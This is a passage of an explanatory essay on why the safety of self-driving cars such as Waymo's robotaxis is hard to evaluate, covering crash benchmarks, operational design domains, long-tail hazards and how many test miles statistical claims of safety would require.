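# Why the safety of self-driving cars is hard to evaluate

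## What would it mean to show that a self-driving car is safe?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle driven by hardware and software instead of a person. Engineers call this an automated driving system. The best-known examples of self-driving cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no driver aboard. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the most data about them. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, according to safety figures Waymo posts online. The company calls these rider-only miles, though they include miles driven with no passenger aboard.

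Regulators must decide where self-driving cars may operate, and companies must decide whether each new version of their software is ready for the road. Both want to know whether the car is safe, but people use "safe" for several different claims, and good evidence for one can be almost no evidence for another. Telling these claims apart takes some knowledge of how the car drives and how companies and regulators count crashes.

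### From the sensors to the brakes

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned a corner, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation, and its opening document lists one injury (NHTSA, 2026).

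*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical chain of steps behind a braking decision of this kind. The chain starts with sensors, which on Waymo's cars are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the exact shape of the scene, cameras capture signs and the colors of traffic lights, and radar measures the speed of objects and works through rain and fog. A stored map adds the layout of the street. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a parked SUV and a small pedestrian moving left. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next several seconds, including whether the child will stop at the edge of the SUV or keep running. Planning software then chooses a trajectory,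 which is a path with a speed at each point, and control software converts it into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

A late detection, a forecast that the child would stop, or a plan that braked too gently could each lead to the same collision, so the collision alone does not show which step went wrong. The assessment also depends on which decision is judged. The braking looks good because energy of motion grows with the square of speed, so at 6 mph the car had about an eighth of the energy it had at 17. But the car was going 17 mph because of earlier planning, on a street where NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles.

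In the classical design, each step in this chain is a separate module, which may mix machine learning with conventional signal processing. This makes faults easier to trace, but engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). "End-to-end" designs instead train the whole chain together to drive well. Waymo combines the two approaches. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one learned model fuses the sensor readings, and a second, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer, which also uses AI techniques, then checks each proposed trajectory against physical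 limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a similar use of large pre-trained models at Tesla and the British company Wayve. On these descriptions, nearly everything between the raw readings and the chosen path comes from training, so engineers cannot simply read the program to learn what the car will do when a child runs into the road and have to test it instead.

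### Supervised and driverless systems

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a person could drive). The most important boundary for judging safety is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and the system, and correct the system's mistakes. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, the system must bring the car to a stable stop by itself if it cannot continue. The levels define the roles of the person and the system but don't measure how well either performs them. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who neglects the road while cruise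 control is on but still has the role of driver.

The crash record of a supervised system therefore reflects both the software and the human driver. If the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 of every 100, one error will go uncaught every million miles. The crash record alone cannot show whether that low rate is due to good software or a vigilant driver, so it cannot show whether the crash rate would stay low or rise a hundredfold without the driver. A driverless car's crash record reflects the system itself, along with any remote staff who advise it when it gets stuck.

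Supervision also removes evidence about how the car handles unusual situations, where evidence is scarcest. Waymo notes in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), a filing to California regulators, that its trained test drivers are more likely to take over in atypical traffic, which is where it would be most useful to know what the car would have done. Waymo argues elsewhere that nothing substitutes for driverless miles. That argument holds even though Waymo has a commercial reason to make it, since some of its competitors build up from driver assistance.

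Official crash counts for driverless cars and Level 2 driver-assistance systems are not directly comparable. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report a driverless crash that causes property damage above a threshold. For Level 2, they must report only crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is struck. Many Level 2 cars belong to private owners and record little data, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash. The order also does not require companies to report mileage, so calculating crash rates requires mileage data from another source.

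### The operational design domain

Every automated driving system in service has an operational design domain, which is the limited set of places, road types, speeds, weather conditions and times of day that its engineers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Waymo's domain in California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last approved in November 2025, is far wider. Within a mapped area, it includes freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at every speed limit and at all hours, in any rain or fog. The main exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. An earlier DMV approval covered parts of two counties, roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, and only light fog. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit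 Holders* lists Zoox, a competitor, with a limit of 45 mph in San Francisco, in conditions no worse than light rain and fog. The conditions covered by "safe within its domain" have therefore differed between companies, and for Waymo they have changed over time.

Domains also differ in how precisely anyone can check them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines the domain of an automated parking system in measurable units, where heavy rain begins at 0.77 centimeters an hour and the densest class of fog at visibility under 60 meters. A phrase like "all rain" sets no limit that a sensor could detect the car crossing. Broad terms also commit the developer to handling many situations that the definition doesn't list. For example, a domain that includes freeways also includes freeways with some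 lanes closed for construction.

### Counting crashes

The outcomes below follow the definitions that Waymo uses for its comparisons with human drivers. Each category includes the ones beneath it.

| Outcome | What counts |
|---|---|
| Crash | Any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death |
| Injury crash | At least one person, inside or outside the car, is hurt to any degree |
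| Serious-injury crash | A police report records an incapacitating injury or a death |
| Fatal crash | At least one person dies |

Serious-injury figures include deaths because otherwise a system that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would appear to improve. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful one.

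The broadest category is the least useful for comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions to the police, and NHTSA estimates that even injury crashes go unreported about 32 percent of the time. Researchers therefore focus on injuries and airbag deployments.

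Incidents per million miles is a rate used to compare fleets of different sizes. It is the number of crashes of a given kind, divided by the miles driven, times one million. A fleet with 20 injury crashes in 10 million miles has a rate of 2. In 2022, American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles. Compared with the crash rate, a fleet exactly as good as human drivers would look more than 70 percent worse.

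### Three claims in one word

Companies most often claim that their cars crash less than the average human driver. Waymo's figures strongly support this, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77. Both figures are averages. Waymo's covers all the streets its cars drove and everyone they met, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would find a benchmark of sober drivers valuable, but nobody records how many miles sober people drive.

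A different claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. This claim is about future risk, and it involves a judgment about which risks people should have to accept. Standards and law supply some of the criteria. A risk can be small on average and still unreasonable, for instance if the company could easily remove it or if it falls mainly on schoolchildren. Waymo says explicitly that its crash comparison does not settle whether the risk is unreasonable. For that it relies on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which it completes before release.

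Another claim is that the car competently handles a particular situation, such as a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars have had trouble with this. The company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses between September and November 2025, and no collisions. Waymo updated the software that November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios's *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo had announced its fix. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that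 most of the violations came after the fix.

None of the 12 cited violations changed Waymo's crash rate, because none ended in a crash. Even if one had, the effect would have been tiny. For example, a fleet might drive 100 million miles and have 67 injury crashes, where average human drivers would have had 377. Suppose it also meets 1,000 stopped school buses, illegally passes 500 of them, and injures a child once. That crash raises its rate from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet still has less than a fifth as many injury crashes as average human drivers would, even though it is incompetent around school buses.

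Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it cannot show failures on freeways. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into active construction zones, and the company issued a recall because its cars might enter closed freeway lanes and keep going. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but the comparison would not have included them if there had been any.

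### Past miles and future driving

All of this evidence describes past driving. The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software, and Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few in each group for firm statistics. Pooling is reasonable for assessing how the service has affected road safety so far. Deciding whether to release the next version is harder, because Waymo continually retrains its models on what its cars encounter, and each new version starts with no driverless miles of its own.

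The roads also change. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. A company that wants to drive in a snowy city, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, must judge how new software will behave in conditions where the old software was never used. Past miles help with that judgment only to the extent that someone can show the new driving will resemble the old in the ways that affect safety, which the number of miles does not show.

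## How does safety depend on where and when the car drives?

A car's crash rate depends on both how well it drives and what it encounters on the road. One formula can account for both by adding up the risk from every scenario. A scenario is a short stretch of driving described by the road, the other road users and how they move.

R = Σ w(s) × r(s)

Here w(s) is how often scenario s occurs, r(s) is the chance of a crash when it does, and R is the overall risk. Better software mainly lowers r(s), while w(s) depends mostly on the city, the hour, the weather and where the company sends its cars.

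In a simplified example, a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles in easy conditions and 5 in hard ones. If 95 percent of its miles are easy, its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5, or 0.725 crashes per million miles. If the company then expands into a busier district and only 80 percent of the miles are easy, the rate nearly doubles to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.4, even though the car hasn't changed.

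The mix of easy and hard miles can even reverse a comparison. Suppose human drivers have 0.6 crashes per million miles in easy conditions and 6 in hard ones, both higher than the car's rates. If 95 percent of their miles are easy, their overall rate is 0.87. A car with the 80/20 mix would then look about 60 percent worse than human drivers, even though it crashes less often in both conditions. A company could also make cars that are worse than human drivers look better by keeping them on easy streets.

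### How much human crash rates vary

Crash data from human drivers is the best evidence of how large these effects are on real roads, because humans drive far more miles and have far more crashes than any robotaxi fleet. The table gives the human benchmarks that Waymo publishes for the five areas it serves, in crashed vehicles per million miles on surface streets.

| Area | Injury crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Crashes with an airbag deployment |
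|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.15 | 1.23 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.17 | 2.32 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.39 | 1.93 |

The injury rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the rate in Phoenix, but the airbag rate is less than 1.5 times as high. One possible reason is that hitting a pedestrian or cyclist can cause an injury without setting off an airbag. Differences in reporting may also contribute. Waymo applies one national correction for unreported injury crashes to every city, although it acknowledges evidence that reporting differs from place to place.

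The overall human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is an average across areas, weighted by Waymo's miles in each. If Waymo had driven its 82 million San Francisco miles in Phoenix instead, the benchmark would be 2.33, even if people drove no better.

Fatal-crash rates vary even more widely. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares the 50 most populous U.S. urban areas and reports that the fatal-crash rate on surface streets is 8.4 times higher in Memphis than in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and about a third of Memphis's. Across all 50 areas, the fatal-crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

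Crash risk also depends on the time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined 2023 crash records with detailed traffic counts from four counties where Waymo operates in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People drive only about 1.5 percent of their miles overnight, so an all-day average barely reflects those hours. The overnight share of Waymo's driving is about four times as large.

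These figures show where human drivers crash, which may not be where self-driving software is most likely to fail. Streets are dangerous at 2 a.m. partly because some drivers are drunk or tired. A robotaxi shares the road with those drivers, but alcohol and fatigue don't affect its own driving. Conversely, stopped school buses add little to human crash rates, but Waymo's cars have had trouble with them.

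### Matching a human benchmark to a fleet's miles

Robotaxis concentrate on busy commercial areas, where human crash rates tend to be high, so comparing them with a citywide average can be unfair to them. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, devised a correction using 21.9 million of Waymo's driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix. Their method has four steps:

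1. Divide the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometers.
2. In each cell, divide the number of human-driven cars that crashed by the miles that human drivers drove there. The crashes came from 2022 police records and the miles from federal traffic data.
3. Multiply each cell's human crash rate by the share of the fleet's miles that fell in that cell.
4. Add up the results.

This is the same weighted sum, but s is now a map cell instead of a scenario, r(s) is the human crash rate in that cell, and w(s) is Waymo's mileage there. It estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles across the city as Waymo's fleet does.

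For example, imagine a city with two cells, downtown and the suburbs. Human drivers have 160 crashes in 20 million miles downtown, a rate of 8 per million miles, and 240 crashes in 80 million miles in the suburbs, a rate of 3. The citywide rate is 400 crashes in 100 million miles, or 4 per million. But a fleet that drives 60 percent of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a benchmark of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3, or 6. If that fleet has 5 crashes per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers when compared with the citywide rate, but better when compared with the matched benchmark.

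The correction raised the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in San Francisco from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, an increase of 38 percent. In Maricopa County, the increase was 14 percent. For serious-injury crashes, the correction raised the San Francisco benchmark by 47 percent but barely changed the one for Los Angeles.

The correction also changed as the service grew. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighborhood with fewer human crashes per mile than the rest of the city. The matched benchmark was therefore below the citywide one, and a citywide comparison would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. As the service spread to the northeast of the city, the matched benchmark rose above the citywide one, so the same comparison would have understated it.

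Chen and colleagues corrected separately for time of day in San Francisco, the only one of the three counties with suitable data. In the table, a relative rate of 1 is the human average over the whole day.

| Time of day | Share of Waymo's miles | Share of human miles | Relative human rate of airbag crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.87 |
| 6–9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.52 |
| 9 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.87 |
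| 3:30–6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.85 |
| 6:30 p.m.–3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.52 |

Weighting these rates by Waymo's hours raised the benchmark by 16 percent for airbag crashes and 7 percent for police-reported crashes, with no clear change for fatal crashes. The human figures dated from 2016, and the study could not adjust for place and time together. Scanlon and colleagues later adjusted for both together and found that human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. The benchmarks that Waymo posts online still adjust only for place, so they probably understate how often people would crash on Waymo's schedule.

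Waymo employees did this work, and a higher human benchmark makes Waymo look better. But the correction does not always favor the company, as the early miles in the Sunset show, and Waymo publishes the crash and mileage figures for each cell so that others can repeat the calculation. A more serious problem is that the cells have to be fairly large, because the federal traffic data lack road-by-road counts for many small local streets and police often record crash locations imprecisely. A single cell can contain both a quiet street and a dangerous junction, and the method does not show which one the fleet mostly drives on. The method also does not adjust for weather or season.

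The correction also adjusts only the human crash rate, so it estimates how people would do on Waymo's streets and can't show how Waymo's cars would do elsewhere. A company could use the same arithmetic to forecast its crash rate in a new city, but it would need its own car's r(s) for every condition the car would meet there, including those, such as snow, that its past miles may not cover.

### The long tail

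Some hazards are so rare that nobody has measured how often they occur, even in cities where a fleet drives every day. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gives the example of a person carrying a disco ball down the street (Tech Brew, 2026). Engineers call these hazards the long tail. Each one adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, but there may be so many that together they account for much of the risk.

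Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that the long tail of rare hazards limits how much a company can improve safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. Suppose there are 1,000 types of hazard that a car cannot handle, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. Together they cause one dangerous event every 100,000 miles. In a million miles of testing, the car has about ten such events, very probably all of different types. If engineers fix all ten, 990 types remain. The car then goes about 101,000 miles between events instead of 100,000, so the fixes have removed about 1 percent of the risk.

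Now suppose there are only ten types, each occurring once per million miles. The car again has one event every 100,000 miles and about ten in the test. Some types repeat, so the ten events involve six or seven types, and fixing those removes more than 60 percent of the risk. The number of failures is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how much the fixes will reduce the risk. Whether the same failures recur is a better clue, because if nearly every failure is new, most of the hazards are still undiscovered.

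A large fleet finds rare hazards sooner. In 271 million driverless miles, Waymo would have met about 93 percent of the 1,000 hazard types in the first example. But there could be many more types, each much rarer. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, considers 100,000 types that each occur once per 100 billion miles. Waymo would have met about 0.3 percent of those. Nobody knows which example is closer to real roads.

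A car's measured crash rate already includes crashes caused by rare hazards on its current streets, so the argument does not show that a car with a low rate is more dangerous there than the rate indicates. If rare hazards were causing ten injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's overall rate could not be 0.67. But the argument does suggest that further fixes may bring little improvement, and that a new city may have rare hazards of its own. A low injury rate is also weak evidence about very rare events that could kill many people at once.

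Many rare hazards are unusual combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two people who each have a hand on the pole of a stop sign. One is a pedestrian leaning on a fixed sign, so a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. The other is a construction worker holding up a portable sign, so the car should wait until the worker turns it around. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements.

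### One skill for many hazards

The arithmetic above assumes that fixing one hazard doesn't help with the others. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends this assumption. It argues that the number of unusual situations grows exponentially because the world varies in so many ways at once, and that each rare problem differs in kind from the rest.

In practice, though, many hazards have something in common. A car that brakes for any solid object in its path, for example, does not need to recognize a disco ball. Suppose the 1,000 types fall into 20 families of 50, and a fix for one member works for its whole family. Ten failures would then involve about eight families, and fixing them would remove about 40 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent. Koopman partly accepts this point in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where he notes that generalizing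 from road data to whole classes of unusual situations will help, though perhaps not enough.

Waymo directly tests one such general skill, collision avoidance. In *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues accept that the number of possible scenarios may be infinite. Their tests cover conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent evasive action. A car that reliably brakes or swerves in time can avoid many collisions whose causes its engineers did not anticipate.

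Waymo also points out that its cars drive millions of miles a week and regularly encounter pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. It argues that its crash rates could not be so low if the cars handled such situations badly. The low crash rates are good evidence that the cars can handle hazards the fleet encounters every week, but much weaker evidence that they can handle hazards it has encountered once or never.

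Emergency braking does not help when the danger depends on what a scene means. The space beside a stopped school bus may be clear, and a closed freeway lane may look drivable. Handling these situations depends more on noticing that something is odd. Koopman recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle, with what seemed to be a clear gap between them. The scene felt wrong, so he slowed down, and then realized that the dog was straining against a leash too thin to see. He had never met that hazard before, but slowing down gave him time to understand it. Robotaxi companies use remote staff to help in a similar way, but the staff can help only if the car recognizes that it needs them.

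How much one fix helps with other hazards therefore depends on the system. A company can test this by training the car on some hazards of one type and checking whether it also improves on others of that type left out of the training.

### Why a written domain is always incomplete

A company can also reduce the number of hazards its cars face by limiting where they drive, which is one purpose of an operational design domain. But an enormous number of situations can still arise within that area. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list other things a developer has to consider, including funeral processions, street dining, water-filled potholes and the chairs that residents of some cities put out to reserve parking spaces. They expect the list to be incomplete.

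Even a complete list of conditions would not be enough, because conditions occur in combination. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance take six conditions for an automated parking system (headlights, surrounding light, rain, fog, snow and the car's speed) and divide each into two to five levels. This gives 1,350 combinations, a few of them impossible. Ten more conditions with three levels each would bring the total to about 80 million, not counting what other road users might do.

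Testing each condition separately would take far fewer tests, but it can miss dangerous combinations. A car might cope with rain and with low sun, yet fail to see a pedestrian when low sun reflects off a wet road. Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations are dangerous even when engineers have dealt with every factor in them. They also warn against dismissing a combination as unlikely, because unlikely events happen often across a large fleet.

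Lists of operating conditions leave out some factors. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions depend on what people understand about how conditions vary. Few people would have thought to list the color of a raincoat, but Koopman reports that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones.

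The international standard ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023) is meant to make these descriptions more systematic. It sorts conditions into three branches: scenery, meaning anything fixed in place, such as roads and traffic lights; environmental conditions, such as weather, light and radio connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning traffic and the car itself. Each branch divides further. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which has a type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface.

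Two of its rules make vague descriptions harder to write. A developer who names a broad condition also includes every narrower condition within it, so if a car can handle only light rain, its domain must state an explicit limit, such as less than 2.5 millimeters an hour. Developers can also link conditions, for instance by allowing 70 km/h on dry days and 40 km/h in rain. A few such links can cover many combinations without listing each one, if someone knows which conditions interact.

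In its standard, ISO distinguishes the operational design domain from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions in which the car will have to work. ISO acknowledges that in practice no written design domain will cover everything in the target domain, so it calls for clear boundaries and a fallback maneuver for when the car leaves its design domain.

A written domain specifies which conditions the car may drive in, but not how often it will meet them. Two fleets with identical written domains could have very different crash rates if one drives mostly in the suburbs at midday and the other mostly downtown after midnight. Koopman and Fratrik recommend that developers also describe the expected distribution of conditions, including rare ones within the domain.

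## How many test miles would it take to show safety?

If a company keeps its cars' software and the mix of conditions they drive in fixed, including where and when they drive, the cars' overall risk is a single unknown number. The most direct way to learn it is to drive and count what goes wrong. The distance required depends on how rare the outcome is and what the company wants to claim. For deaths, it ranges from tens of millions of miles to hundreds of billions.

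### A record with no deaths

The easiest case to calculate is a fleet with no deaths at all. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)^n. To rule out a death rate of p or higher, the fleet needs so many death-free miles that a car with that rate would have been unlikely to manage them. Statisticians usually take "unlikely" to mean a chance of at most 5 percent, which they call 95 percent confidence:

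(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p, so

n ≈ 3 / p

In *Driving to safety*, a much-cited study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The result was 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

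The 95 percent means that a car with a death rate equal to or higher than that of human drivers would fail the test at least 95 percent of the time. It is easy to misread as the probability that the car is at least as safe as they are.

A much shorter test is close to useless. At the death rate for human drivers, one death occurs on average every 92 million miles. But a car with that rate still has a 37 percent chance of driving 92 million miles without a death, which is the same record a perfect car would have. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, used this kind of calculation in 2017 to argue that a test of that length cannot reliably tell a flawed system from a perfect one. If the test is three times as long, the chance of seeing no deaths falls to 5 percent.

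Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail the test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even a car with a tenth of the human rate would fail about a quarter of the time. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that the car is worse than human drivers. The company can keep testing after a death, but the same statistical method then requires about 435 million miles in total, or 578 million if there is a second death.

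The required mileage depends on the traffic death rate used as the benchmark, which changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement slightly to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. The 2025 figure is the better one to use because death rates usually climb in the second half of the year. In 2021, when the rate peaked at 1.38, a fleet would have needed only 217 million miles.

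The number of test miles needed depends more on the place than on the year. NHTSA estimates that in 2025 Arizona had 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles and Massachusetts had 0.57. Showing that self-driving cars match human drivers would take about 200 million miles without a death in Arizona and 526 million in Massachusetts, because ruling out a lower death rate takes more miles.

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million driverless miles, almost exactly the number required at the 2025 rate. But the formula would apply to those miles only if no one had died in crashes during them and a single, unchanged system had driven them all. The national rate also counts each death once, even when two vehicles collide, so a company that counts every death in any crash involving its cars uses a stricter standard.

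### Why some answers run to billions of miles

A record with no deaths shows only that the death rate is probably below some limit. Estimating the rate, or showing that it is somewhat lower than the human rate, takes much more driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's main results, all at 95 percent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
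|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from how much random counts vary. If a fleet has x deaths, the count would typically vary by about √x if the fleet could drive the same miles again. The 95 percent margin of error, as a share of the death rate, is 1.96/√x. A margin of 20 percent therefore requires 96 deaths, which corresponds to 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

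For the 11 billion, suppose the car's true death rate is λ = 0.872 per 100 million miles, 20 percent below the human rate H. The number of miles needed to show that it is lower is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The calculation uses 1.645 so that a car no safer than human drivers has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, meaning it is declared safer than they are. It uses 0.842 so that a car 20 percent safer than human drivers has an 80 percent chance of passing, which statisticians call 80 percent power. With these values, the test would need 11.3 billion miles.

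Later authors often quote a figure of about 5 billion miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), for example, gives it as RAND's result. The figure comes from an earlier step in the same study, where Kalra and Paddock leave out the 0.842. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43, which is just low enough to count as a significant difference. But the car's actual count would vary by six or seven in either direction, and about half the time it would be too high to show that the car is safer. The 11 billion figure is therefore the better one for planning a test.

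The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Showing a 5 percent reduction in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while showing that a car halved it would take between one and two billion. All these figures are calculated as if the human death rate were known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that it is an estimate, and that allowing for its uncertainty would require still more miles.

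When the study appeared, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The conclusion that fleets would need decades or centuries depended partly on that scale. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would cover 275 million in about a year, though 11 billion would still take more than 40 years. But a company can usually drive that much only by running a commercial service, so most of the miles would come after the decision to release the cars. The conclusion that test driving cannot establish a low death rate before release still holds.

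Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing a car's injury rate takes about one-seventieth as many miles as testing its death rate. A robotaxi service can drive that far within months or a few years. A low injury rate is also some evidence of a low death rate, but it is weak evidence about rare faults that kill.

### The older argument about testing

Engineers had met this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that people demand of life-critical software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, summarizes the conclusion that some systems need "ultra-high reliability", meaning reliability so high that the failure-free testing required to gain confidence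 in it would be infeasible.

Under the 3/p formula, a lower failure rate p takes more testing to demonstrate. A common target for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running continuously.

A related calculation shows that a perfect record is limited evidence of future reliability. Suppose an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, then watches a system run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run another t hours without a failure is only 50 percent. After ten thousand hours without a failure, the assessor has decent evidence that the system will get through the next thousand, but almost none that it will get through the next ten million.

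These arguments show that testing is infeasible beyond a certain scale, so their force depends on how much testing is practical. At an average speed of 25 mph, human drivers have about one death per 3.7 million hours. That rate is about 270 times less demanding than the aircraft target, and large fleets can drive enough miles to demonstrate it. But if the public wants robotaxis to be 100 times safer than human drivers, the test would require 27 billion miles without a failure, so most of the confidence has to come from something other than driving.

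### Adding what is known beforehand

A company knows a good deal about its car before road testing begins, from simulation, track tests and design checks. The RAND calculations don't use this information, but Bayesian inference uses it to choose a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and then updates those probabilities as the miles come in. This gives the probability that the car's death rate is below the benchmark, which is what people usually want to know.

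The difficulty is choosing the prior. When there are many failures, the data soon outweigh the prior, but when there are few or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Nobody can justify a complete curve of probabilities for a new kind of car. Analysts often pick a curve because it makes the mathematics convenient, which adds assumptions that no one has defended.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for only a few beliefs. Their main example has two:

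1. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, with no more than 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
2. The assessor is certain that the death rate is at least one per quadrillion miles, because tires and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

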